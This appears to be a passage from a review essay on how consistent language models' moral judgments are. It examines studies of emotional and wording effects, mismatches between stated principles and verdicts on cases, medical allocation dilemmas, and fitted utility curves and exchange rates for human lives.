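Emotional detail can also concern the person whose conduct the model is judging. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, tested this with 4,678 contested situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-5.1 added a positive and a negative emotion to each one. Someone who buys a purebred puppy instead of adopting from a shelter, for instance, does so "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in the other. Seven models then rated how acceptable the action was, from 1 to 7. These are the average changes from the version without an emotion:

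| Rater | Positive emotion | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 |

Saim and Jiang conclude that positive emotions make models more lenient and negative ones make them harsher. Only four of the seven models show both patterns. The effect is large in the two smallest models and slight in GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash.

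They also conclude that people don't show this pattern, but the human data come from four people who rated 100 situations each. After a negative emotion, one person's average rating fell by 0.26 and another's rose by 0.85. All four rated every version of each situation, so they could notice that only the emotion had changed and try to be consistent. The models rated each version separately.

Many of these pairs are not matched, because the narrator's emotion can be morally relevant. One sentence template, "Out of [emotion], [situation]", makes the emotion a motive. For anyone who thinks motives matter, cutting off a relative out of compassion is a different act from doing it out of anger. Remorse made models more lenient even though it is a negative emotion, perhaps because it suggests that the person recognises they did something wrong. A human judge might reason the same way.

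A second test avoids this problem. It uses sets of four claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, someone might expect their boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is an anniversary (reasonable) or because they cheated on him (unreasonable). The test adds the same emotion to all four claims, so the emotion gives no reason to rate the unreasonable ones above the reasonable ones. When the emotion was negative, Llama-3.1-8B still did so in 20% of the sets. GPT-5.1 did so in 3%, which may be little more than ordinary variation between runs.

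The smaller models were the most sensitive here, whereas in Sauter and Schirmer's experiment the larger open models were. In that experiment, the emotional shift averaged about 9 points for the four open models with more than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and about 5 for the eleven smaller ones. Both results could be right, because a more capable model might learn both to ignore a narrator's mood and to take a victim's suffering more seriously. But Sauter and Schirmer's result could easily be a coincidence, since it rests on only four larger open models.

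### Concrete words in the models' own arguments

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, measured the concreteness of models' arguments rather than of the dilemmas. Six models rated how acceptable it was to harm someone for a greater benefit, either alone or after discussing it in groups of two or three. The researchers scored the words in each argument on a published scale from 1 (most abstract, such as "freedom") to 5 (most concrete, such as "rock").

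The concreteness of arguments was barely correlated with the acceptability ratings they accompanied. The correlation was 0.08 for models working alone, −0.03 for pairs and −0.04 for groups of three. Even the largest correlation accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings (0.08² = 0.0064).

These results don't show that concrete descriptions have no effect. All the arguments scored between about 2.0 and 2.6 for concreteness, a range so narrow that a correlation would be hard to detect. A model can also respond to a vivid dilemma with an abstract argument about rights and consequences. Testing the effect of description would require scoring the dilemmas themselves for concreteness and keeping their facts the same.

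Verdicts may depend on whose suffering gets attention. In the same study, arguments that focused more on harm went with lower acceptability ratings, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.19. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that these arguments dwell on the person who would be sacrificed. The emotional version of the hostage dilemma draws attention to the people who would be saved, and it shifts verdicts the other way.

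### Changes caused by wording alone

Models also change their verdicts after edits that have nothing to do with suffering. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) used dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must kill one of two groups. The paper tested each dilemma with 16 prompts that differed in trivial ways, such as labelling the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". Llama 3.1 70B, the most consistent of the four models in this comparison, gave the same answer to all 16 prompts in 12.6% of dilemmas, and Llama 3 8B did so in 1.3%.

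Some of this inconsistency is chance, because the models sampled their answers. Changing the symbols that separate parts of the prompt altered about 11% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers, so chance probably accounts for no more than that. Swapping the labels on the two options altered 37%, and most of those changes must come from a preference for particular labels or positions.

Such preferences can be mistaken for moral ones. An earlier study had concluded from similar dilemmas that models share many human priorities, but Oh and Demberg found that its scenarios were unbalanced. The option labelled "Case 1" involved the larger group about three times as often as the smaller one, so a model that usually picked "Case 1" appeared to base its choices on group size. Sauter and Schirmer avoid this problem by presenting the two actions in both orders.

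The phrasing of the question can have an even larger effect. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, replicated a study of two famous dilemmas. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge version, one has to push someone off a bridge to stop the trolley. The original prompt named the dilemma without describing it and asked "Should I pull the lever?". Himmelreich also reversed the order of "yes" and "no", described the dilemma in full, or asked whether the action was "morally permissible". Each figure is the percentage of 100 answers that were "yes":

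| Model and dilemma | Original | Order reversed | Described in full | "Permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trolley | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| GPT-4o, footbridge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, footbridge | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini, footbridge | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3, footbridge | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

GPT-4o's jump from 14% to 99% in the trolley problem comes mostly from giving clear verdicts more often, not from a change of moral view. Under the original prompt, 69% of its answers were refusals or gave no clear verdict, and only 17% were "no". The questions also differ in meaning, since one can think it permissible to pull a lever without thinking that the person asking should do it. GPT-4o-mini's answers may be weak evidence of its moral views, because in the trolley problem it kept saying "yes" even when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

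The column for dilemmas described in full comes closest to comparing abstract and concrete descriptions, because it replaces a short label with a scene that has people in it. With the full description, o3-mini's approval of pushing the man rose from 2% to 71%, and its refusals fell from 86% to zero. Because of those refusals, the original prompt had produced only 14 clear answers, two of them "yes". The longer description may have made the model more willing to answer and also changed its answers, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

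Himmelreich also found that a model's verdicts can change over time even when the model version and prompt stay the same. GPT-4o's answer to the original trolley prompt was "yes" 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% on 14 March. The drop is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Himmelreich suggests that OpenAI may have changed the safety filters around the model. A tester who ran the plain dilemmas one week and the vivid ones the next could mistake a change like this for an effect of vividness.

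This may have affected Sauter and Schirmer's results on OpenAI's models, which they queried over four days in November 2025. But it can't explain the overall pattern, because they ran 13 of the 22 models from downloaded copies that no company could alter between questions.

A model's verdict can also depend on which option the question mentions. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025; first released in 2024 as *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*), Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models with 474 people on realistic dilemmas. Most models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, while people did not. Such a model might answer "no" both when asked whether to report a colleague and when asked whether to keep quiet. The same bias appeared with everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Comparisons between models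 with and without fine-tuning suggest that the bias comes from training models as chatbots.

A bias like this can be much larger than a description shift and still leave most of the shift intact. Suppose a model would favour closing the factory with probability 0.55 after the death rate and 0.70 after the names, but turns a third of its "yes" answers into "no". The results then depend heavily on the question:

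| Question | Closes after rate | Closes after names | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Should the regulator close it?" | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| "Should the regulator keep it open?" | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The wording of the question changes each verdict by 33 points, but the shift between descriptions is 10 points with either wording. The bias reduces this shift from its true value of 15 points but doesn't hide it. A large wording effect is therefore no reason to dismiss a smaller description shift, if the tester uses the same questions for both descriptions. The main risk is a wording effect that is stronger for one description than for the other, as when a vivid text triggers more refusals.

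Cheung and colleagues also found that models favored inaction over action more strongly than people did, which affects how to interpret the results from the hostage dilemma. In that dilemma, breaking the rule against killing requires action. When screams make a model more likely to favor killing the leader, they may be weakening its bias toward inaction, its adherence to the rule, or both. A dilemma in which following the rule requires action and breaking it does not could help separate these effects.

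### How much vividness contributes

The average emotional shift of about six points is probably real. It has the same direction in all 22 models, it remains after averaging over question forms and option orders, and random answering can't fully explain it. It is unclear whether vividness causes the shift or whether almost any extra clause in favour of breaking the rule would do the same.

The emotional versions are about a third longer than the originals, and Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant changes. Nobody knows how far the verdicts would have moved if the extra words had added only irrelevant details, such as where and on what day the gang took the hostages.

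Their consequentialist versions give a partial answer. These add almost as many words as the emotional ones, in much drier language, and shift verdicts by about 10 points, compared with 6 for the emotional versions. So a clause doesn't need to be vivid to have an effect of this size. The screams might work the same way as the dry clause, by giving the model another reason to rescue the hostages. The comparison is imperfect because the consequentialist clause also adds the gang's future crimes, and because some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, responded more to emotion or personal ties than to consequences.

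So six points is best treated as an upper limit on the average effect of vividness, unless irrelevant text happens to push models the other way. The true figure could be close to zero. To measure it, a tester would have to state the same suffering in plain and vivid language. With invented results for one model, the comparison might look like this:

| Clause added to the hostage dilemma | Probability of killing the leader |
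|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| The gang took the hostages from a bus on a Tuesday | 0.31 |
| A recording shows that the hostages are terrified and asking for help | 0.35 |
| The same recording, with the screams described | 0.37 |

The total shift here is 7 points. One comes from adding any text at all, four from the information that the hostages are terrified, and only two from the vivid language. Even if a model should ignore the vivid language, it might be right to respond to the information about the hostages' terror if it had not already assumed that they were afraid.

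The tester should also write a version that describes the leader's death just as vividly, and another that describes both sides vividly. If vivid detail about the leader lowered the probability by as much as the screams raised it, and including both left it unchanged, the model would be responding to whichever side the text described more fully. That would be a serious weakness in a model that advises people, because the person asking for a verdict also chooses which side to describe more fully.

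## General principles compared with judgments of cases

While the donation and dilemma experiments compare one verdict with another, other studies compare a model's verdicts with its general principles. Researchers ask the model which values matter in general, ask it to judge particular acts, and check whether the first answers predict the second. For example, a model that rates fairness as highly relevant to right and wrong should condemn cheating. An early study found almost no such connection in two models, but its method could have missed a real connection. In later studies, models' choices mostly fit the reasons they give, and some of the reported contradictions are doubtful.

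### Abstract values and particular violations

*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024), an early study, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 with two sets of questions based on moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgments rest on a few basic values, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In the first, a questionnaire about general values, people rate from 0 to 5 how relevant considerations such as unfair treatment are to right and wrong, and how much they agree with general moral statements. In the second, they rate 68 one-sentence vignettes from 1 (not at all wrong) to 5 (extremely wrong). Each vignette describes a violation, such as an athlete taking a shortcut to win a marathon.

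Each model answered both sets in one conversation. The researchers repeated this 200 times, putting the questionnaire first in half of the runs. They kept 189 runs from GPT-4 and 158 from Claude, and treated each run as if it were one human participant. They also tried Gemini Pro and Llama 2, but dropped them because neither model could keep to the answer format.

The table compares the models with people. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely answers about the same value correlate across participants, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. R² is the share of the variation in vignette ratings that the questionnaire scores predict.

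| Who answered | Alpha, questionnaire | Alpha, vignettes | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.17 to 0.38 |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.01 to 0.06 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.04 to 0.10 |

Apart from Claude's questionnaire answers, both models were about as consistent within each set of questions as people were. But their general values predicted very little about how they rated particular violations. The five value scores explained an average of 4% of the variation in GPT-4's ratings and 7% in Claude's, while five meaningless scores would explain about 3% by chance in this many runs. For Claude, the predictive score was purity, and higher purity scores went with harsher ratings of every kind of violation, including unfairness and disloyalty. Claude may therefore have differed between runs mainly in how readily it gave high numbers.

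Unreliable scores predict poorly, so Claude's low alpha on the questionnaire could have hidden a real connection. But the low alpha can't explain the whole result, because R² could still have reached roughly 0.46 × 0.91 = 0.42 if the values behind the two sets of answers had matched perfectly.

### Whether this is hypocrisy

Nunes and colleagues define hypocrisy as a conflict between endorsing a value in the abstract and judging a concrete case that involves the same value. Their example is Alex, who says unfairness is highly relevant to right and wrong but sees nothing wrong with copying a classmate's exam answers. They argue that a model whose answers conflict in this way is not properly aligned with the value, whatever that value is. They accept that others may define hypocrisy differently and that "deception" probably describes a model's behavior poorly. They suggest that models learn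 which answers go together within abstract statements and within concrete cases, without mastering the concept that connects the two.

However, the analysis did not look for runs like Alex. It tested whether the runs that rated a value highest also judged violations of it most harshly, which is a different question. Two invented models show why:

| Run | Relevance of fairness (both models) | Wrongness of cheating, model A | Wrongness of cheating, model B |
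|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 |

Model A rates fairness as important and cheating as wrong in every run, but its R² is 0 because the small changes in one rating from run to run are unrelated to changes in the other. Model B's R² is 1 because its two ratings rise together, even though it resembles Alex in every run.

People differ in their values, but 200 runs of one model may differ mostly by chance. GPT-4's high alphas suggest that its runs differed systematically, but a run that begins a list with high numbers might simply continue with high numbers. Nunes and colleagues defend treating runs as participants because users talk to a chatbot in separate conversations. That is a good reason to check each conversation for contradictions, by counting the runs in which a model calls a value highly relevant and then rates violations of it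 as acceptable.

Another objection is that the two sets of questions may measure different things. Someone can think purity is relevant to morality and still regard most impure acts as only slightly wrong. Researchers took the correlation between people's answers to the two sets as evidence that both measure the same values. By the same reasoning, the lack of a correlation in models' answers may mean that the questions don't measure values in models at all. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites other work in which models' answers varied little and did not relate to one another as the theory predicts.

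Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five newer models on vignettes from the same collection, without the questionnaire. They showed each model two violations at a time and asked which was worse. If a model ranks values consistently and judges cruelty worse than disloyalty and disloyalty worse than unfairness, it should also judge cruelty worse than unfairness. They repeated the comparisons with six sets of vignettes and with each pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models.

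In 36 of the 60 sets of choices, the choices fitted a single ranking of seven kinds of violation. This is far more than chance would produce, since fewer than 1% of the possible patterns of choices form a ranking. But in 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order of the two violations changed the ranking or changed which choices broke it. In one comparison, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and as the second least bad in the other. If the order of two sentences can change the choices this much, a general statement of values is unlikely to predict individual choices. These models answered without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to models that do.

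Wasson and colleagues also acknowledge that people, not models, decided which value each vignette violates. A model might classify the marathon shortcut as disrespect for the organisers' authority as much as unfairness to the other runners. Asking each model to sort the vignettes by value before it rates them would show whether its classifications match the human ones.

### Related questions under one moral framework

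*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) compared a model's answers to several questions about the same situation. The researchers wrote four scenarios and nine prompts for each, three appealing to duties, three to consequences and three to character. Three small models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct) answered all 36 prompts. AI agents and human annotators translated the answers into logical formulas, and the researchers looked for contradictions between answers to the same type of prompt.

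The highest reported contradiction rate was 78%, or seven of nine pairs of answers. All nine pairs were about one scenario and used prompts that appeal to duties. Over the whole study, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18%. The rate was 25% for prompts about duties, 19% for consequences and 8% for character.

Even 18% may be too high, because the prompts in a group can raise different considerations and ask about different acts. In the scenario with the highest rate, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her late husband, and her child tells her he is at the grocery store. One prompt says that lying violates a universal duty to tell the truth. Another says that telling her the truth would put a rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Both then ask whether "this" is morally correct. A model that approves of the lie should answer yes to the first and no to the second.

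Llama's answers to these two prompts are also hard to read as contradictory. In both, lying could be compassionate. In the first, the right choice depends on motives and consequences, while in the second it depends on weighing honesty against harm and considering long-term consequences. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as a conflict because the two conditions are not identical, but someone could accept both, since weighing honesty against harm is one way of taking consequences into account.

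Translating answers into logic can also create conflicts. In a scenario about library funding, Llama called spending on small branches "morally justifiable" and "morally correct" in one answer, and said in another that favouring busy branches could be considered justifiable. The formulas turn the first answer into a strict obligation, which would rule out the second, although in ordinary English two incompatible options can both be justifiable.

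The prompts never name a framework or tell the model to adopt one, so a model that mentions consequences after a prompt about duty is not contradicting a framework it had agreed to follow. A stricter test would first have the model state a principle, for example that lying is permissible only to prevent serious harm. The tester would then ask for a yes or no on several cases that the principle clearly settles, and repeat each question to measure chance variation.

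### Reasons and choices in the same answer

A model can also contradict itself within one answer, by arguing for one thing and choosing another. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man may save his wife's life by stealing a drug he can't afford. Another model sorted the arguments into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to applying universal principles.

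Eighty-six percent of the answers fell into the top two stages, which few adults reach. The stage of the argument was strongly associated with the action chosen (Cramér's V = 0.61, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). However, some models combined high-stage arguments with choices that the researchers considered typical of lower stages, a mismatch they call "moral decoupling". It was most pronounced in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and least pronounced in the large reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B.

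This probably does not show a contradiction, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people at the same stage can defend opposite choices. One of the paper's analyses treats breaking a rule as the principled choice. By that measure, a model would seem inconsistent if it argued from a patient's right to know and concluded that the doctor should tell the truth, because telling the truth is also what the rule requires. The choices also depended heavily on the dilemma. Nearly all models chose to break the rule in the trolley problem and to follow it in the doctor's case.

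A simpler check would be to delete the final choice from each answer and ask readers to guess it from the argument. If readers usually guessed wrong for one model, its arguments would not match its choices.

### Responsibility and scarce medical care

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) studied a more practical decision, in which two patients need a kidney and only one is available. Patient A has no harmful habits, while Patient B's heavy drinking, drug use or smoking contributed to the kidney failure. The study tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without reasoning, and compared their answers with those of people in an earlier study.

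Models and people rated Patient B almost equally responsible for the harmful behaviour, with averages of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. But they disagreed about who should get the kidney. Patient A was the choice of 67.6% of people, while models chose Patient A 24.7% of the time without reasoning and 9.4% with it. Models mostly chose to decide at random.

Blaming a patient and then ignoring the blame is a contradiction only for someone who believes that blameworthy patients should have lower priority, and the models generally rejected that belief. On average, they rated the unfairness of deciding by Patient B's behaviour at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people. In the reasoning they wrote before answering, the models usually acknowledged the patient's responsibility and then set it aside for the sake of fairness or equal treatment. Hosseini and colleagues therefore describe the models as internally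 consistent but committed to a different principle from most people.

This is probably right for the models that almost always chose at random, but less clear for the others. Without reasoning, models chose Patient A 37.4% of the time when Patient B had known the risks, and 12.6% when Patient B could not easily have found out about them. If it is unfair to allocate kidneys by past behaviour, what Patient B knew should not matter, so some models evidently took blame into account.

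The averages don't show whether those models also rated the practice as unfair. Llama 4 Scout, for instance, chose Patient A almost every time, but its answers would be inconsistent only if it also rated that choice as unfair. Each model answered both questions in the same conversation, so the existing data could show whether its answers conflict. The fairness question came after the choice, which might have led models to give ratings that justified their choice. But they still preferred selecting a patient at random when the allocation question appeared alone.

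### Three ways to restore agreement

When a principle and a verdict do conflict, the conflict alone doesn't show which should change. Suppose a model says that patients should never lose priority for treatment because of their own choices. It then has to give the only available liver to Anna, who has never drunk alcohol, or Ben, who has drunk heavily for years and still does. It chooses Anna and mentions only Ben's drinking. There are three ways to remove the conflict:

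- **Revise the principle.** The model could say that patients may lose priority for risks they took knowingly. Anna still gets the liver.
- **Revise the verdict.** The model could keep the principle and draw lots between Anna and Ben.
- **Name a relevant difference.** The model could say that Ben's drinking would probably damage the new liver, so Anna would gain more years of life. The principle rules out penalising Ben for his choices, but it allows doctors to consider how long the liver would last.

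Each of these restores agreement in the original case, but they lead to different verdicts in new cases. The table assumes that Ben knew the risks of drinking and that the model draws lots whenever it finds no reason to prefer either patient.

| Case | Revised principle | Revised verdict | Relevant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben still drinks | Anna | Draw lots | Anna |
| Ben has stopped, and the liver would last equally long in either patient | Anna | Draw lots | Draw lots |
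| Ben never drank, but a genetic disease would damage the new liver | Draw lots | Draw lots | Anna |

The new cases are especially useful for checking a difference given to explain a choice, because it is easy to find one after the fact, such as Ben being older than Anna or living further from the hospital. If the model's explanation for choosing Anna is that the liver would last longer in her, but it still chooses her when the liver would last equally long in Ben, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

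Hosseini and colleagues came close to running such a check. In their kidney cases, the patients do not differ medically. In a version about hip replacements, smoking makes recovery from surgery harder, which is a reason to prefer the non-smoker that has nothing to do with blame. Models chose the non-smoker 23% of the time in the hip replacement version and 16% of the time in the kidney cases. A few models accounted for the difference, which was not statistically significant, so most models apparently did not treat harder recovery as a reason to depart from equal treatment.

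### The abstract/concrete paradox

In most of these studies, some difference between the general question and the case could justify a model's seemingly contradictory answers. Such a difference is harder to find between Nichols and Knobe's two questions, which are about responsibility in a fully determined universe and about Bill, who murders his family in that universe.

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight psychology experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. The topics include intentional action, deception, consent and hindsight, but not the abstract/concrete paradox.

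One of their results suggests that models might show the paradox more strongly than people do. In an earlier experiment by Knobe, a company chairman starts a profitable programme without caring how it affects the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of people said he harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23% said he helped it intentionally. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro, the figures were 100% and 0%. If models exaggerated the paradox as much, their answers might always deny that anyone in the determined universe can be responsible when asked in the abstract, but always hold Bill responsible when given his case.

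Such a test should use a new story, since Bill's may be in the models' training data. It should also separate the effect of describing a particular person from the effect of describing a horrifying crime. Testers could ask the model in one group of runs whether anyone in that universe can be responsible for murdering their family, and in another group whether a named man who has done so is responsible.

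The tester could then ask both questions in one conversation and see how the model resolves the conflict. It might give up the general claim, excuse the murderer, or argue that his decision was not really determined. The last answer would suggest that the model had dropped the premise, as people may do when they judge Bill.

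## How models value different numbers of lives

A model can have consistent principles and still give a thousand deaths little more weight than a hundred. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had models choose between outcomes to estimate how much the models value different numbers of lives. They found that this value often rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, so each additional life adds less than the one before. They also concluded that GPT-4o would trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. The logarithmic curve may partly result from how they fitted the data. Most of the gap between religions disappeared when a critic stated who would die under each option.

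### From choices to a curve

Each question describes two outcomes and asks "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" Option A might be that 600 Christians are saved from terminal illness, and option B that 500 Muslims are. The model has to answer with a single letter. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question ten times in most experiments, presented the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often the model picked each one.

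The order of the two outcomes matters because models that don't clearly prefer either one often pick the same letter every time. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a 50% preference for each outcome. Mazeika and colleagues interpret such answers as expressing indifference, and found that averaging made the remaining choices easier to predict.

They then looked for a set of utilities, numbers for how much the model values each outcome, that would explain its choices. In their *Thurstonian* model, the utility of an outcome varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

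P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a gap of 0 into a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 into 84% and a gap of 2 into 98%. If two rescues have average utilities of 1.2 and 0.7, each with a variance of 0.5, the gap is 0.5 and the model should choose the first 69% of the time.

A set of utilities can describe a model's choices well only if the model rarely prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The largest models showed such cycles in fewer than 1% of the triples sampled from 500 varied outcomes.

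To study numbers, Mazeika and colleagues offered several quantities of the same good and fitted a curve to the resulting utilities:

U(N) = a ln N + b

The slope *a* measures how strongly utility rises with the number, and *b* is the utility of a single unit, since ln 1 = 0. The paper reports that this curve often fits very well, but goods for which it fitted badly were dropped. The plotted fit is for amounts of wellbeing given to particular individuals, so the paper gives less direct evidence about lives saved.

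### What the logarithm implies

On a logarithmic curve, every tenfold increase adds the same amount of utility:

U(100) − U(10) = a ln 10 = U(10,000) − U(1,000)

Saving 90 more people in the smaller disaster is therefore worth as much as saving 9,000 more in the larger one. This is stronger psychophysical numbing than a square-root curve produces. With b = 0, 10,000 lives count twice as much as 100, compared with ten times as much under a square-root curve.

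The curve also has consequences for gambles. An even chance of saving 10 or 1,000 people has an expected utility of

½ (a ln 10 + b) + ½ (a ln 1,000 + b) = a ln 100 + b = U(100)

If a model with this curve ranks gambles by their expected utility, it would be indifferent between the gamble and saving 100 people for certain, although the gamble saves 505 people on average. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models come closer to ranking gambles this way, but the paper's example is a gamble about money.

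The logarithmic curve can't apply when no lives are saved, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A model that followed the curve there would choose saving one person for certain over a 99% chance of saving 600 and a 1% chance of saving nobody.

A model can even show a description shift if it takes the logarithm of whichever number the text gives. Suppose 1,000 people are in danger. One programme saves 900 of them for certain, so 100 die. The other has an even chance of saving 990 or 700, so either 10 or 300 die.

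| What the text counts | Certain programme | Gamble is equivalent to | Preferred programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| People saved | 900 | √(990 × 700) ≈ 832 | Certain |
| Deaths | 100 | √(10 × 300) ≈ 55 | Gamble |

The outcomes are identical in both rows, and 55 more people die on average under the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal in people.

### When the curve is a fault

When a model chooses between two certain rescues of similar people, the shape of the curve doesn't affect its choice. Any curve that rises with the number of people saved leads the model to save 1,000 people rather than 100.

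The shape of the curve matters when a model has to weigh lives against costs, risks or other goods. An adviser with a logarithmic curve would give up as much to raise a rescue from 10 to 100 people as from 1,000 to 10,000, which is a hundredth as much per additional life in the larger rescue. The ten-thousandth person loses as much by dying as the tenth, so this is hard to defend unless one thinks, like Taurek, that numbers don't count. A mild preference for certainty is easier to defend, but giving up 405 expected lives for certainty shows a strong preference.

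Diminishing value is much more reasonable for money, and perhaps for wellbeing given to one person, than for lives. An extra $1,000 usually helps someone less once they are rich. So the curve that Mazeika and colleagues plot for individuals' wellbeing could be sensible even though the same curve for lives would not be.

The fitting method can also produce a logarithmic curve. If a model always picks the larger number of lives, its choices show how it ranks the outcomes but very little about how far apart it values them. The fit estimates those distances from inconsistent choices, which can occur because the model misjudges quantities as well as because it cares little about the difference.

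Suppose one model values every life equally but misjudges each number with an error of 20% of its size. Another values lives logarithmically, with a constant error of 0.2 when a = 1. The formula above gives almost the same probabilities of choosing the larger rescue for both:

| Larger number divided by smaller | Equal value, proportional error | Logarithmic value, constant error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 74% | 74% |
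| 1.5 | 92% | 92% |
| 2 | 99% | 99% |

A researcher could hardly tell the two models apart from these choices alone, but could do so easily by asking them to choose between saving 100 people for certain and a gamble with equal chances of saving 10 or 1,000. The first model would much prefer the gamble, and the second would be indifferent.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the fitting procedure with seven newer models. For Kimi K2.5, the fitted utility is 2.36 for saving 60 humans, 1.82 for saving two humans, and 1.79 for saving 60 African elephants. The additional 58 people therefore add only 0.54, on a scale that runs down to −2.30 for a single tarantula. Kimi may care little about the difference between two people and sixty. The gap could also be small because both rescues win nearly every comparison with animals, in which case those comparisons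 can't show how far apart the two are.

### The dispute over exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues also used the curves to calculate exchange rates between groups. If Christians and atheists have curves with the same slope *a*, the number of Christian lives that equals one atheist life is

exp((b for atheists − b for Christians) / a)

They found a rate of roughly ten for GPT-4o, and a similar rate for American lives against Japanese ones. Because the formula is exponential, a modest gap in utility can produce a very large ratio when the slope, a, is shallow. With a gap of 0.5, the ratio is 1.6 if a = 1 but 12 if a = 0.2. A high ratio can therefore mean that a model strongly favours one group, or that its choices depend little on the number of lives.

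In an online discussion of the paper, a critic who had rerun the released code argued that GPT-4o might not understand the question as a choice of who lives. The options say that certain people are saved, but not what happens to the others. A model could take them as two pieces of news and say which it would rather hear. The critic therefore added the missing half. One option now said that 600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die, and the other said the reverse. The ratios for GPT-4o fell sharply:

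| Exchange rate | Original question | Deaths stated |
|---|---|---|
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |

The critic was not sure the method could distinguish 1.4 from 1, given its noise. Even with the original wording, the rerun gave 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life, while the paper had reported about ten.

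The paper's first author replied that the two questions describe different states of the world, so their utilities need not match. The original question was meant to measure how good each piece of news is compared with a baseline. The author accepted that the paper should have been clearer about whether the options exclude each other. They also said that adding "who would otherwise die" to the original question had changed the utilities very little, and that letting models reason before answering brought the ratios much closer to 1.

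The critic answered that news of a rescue also reveals that someone was in danger. If someone in the United States is saved from malaria, the surprising part is that they had it at all, which could mean an outbreak. A model might therefore prefer to hear about a rescue in Nigeria without valuing Nigerian lives more. The author responded that this doesn't apply to terminal illness, which exists everywhere.

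The malaria example is a weak guide to questions about terminal illness, but the critic's main point holds. If the original question is about news, the answers can't show that GPT-4o would trade ten Christian lives for one atheist life. If it is about who should live, the two wordings form a matched pair and the model fails description invariance by a wide margin. The ten-to-one ratio is not stable in either case.

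The results with the new wording don't show that GPT-4o treats the groups equally either. Muslims still came first and Christians last, and a ratio of 1.4 would be serious in a real decision about medicine. It is also unclear whether the ratios fell because the model became less sensitive to religion, more sensitive to numbers, or both, since the new wording states every number twice and names both groups in both options. If the gap in utility between atheists and Christians stayed the same, a slope about five times as steep would produce the whole drop from 5.9 to 1.4. The fitted slopes would show which explanation is right, but the discussion reported only ratios.

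Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities correlated strongly across languages, typing errors and different phrasings of the question, but these correlations could stay high even if a change in wording altered the ratio between two similar outcomes severalfold. A correlation over many outcomes mostly reflects the large differences, such as those between a rescue and a catastrophe.

### Two tests from 2023

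Earlier tests on numbers were much simpler. In an informal 2023 experiment, someone asked gpt-3.5-turbo, then a model behind ChatGPT, what share of its revenue a company should spend on a problem that costs each affected employee one working day a week. The model gave the same answer whenever the problem affected more than a quarter of the workforce. Its answers barely changed when affected employees couldn't work at all.

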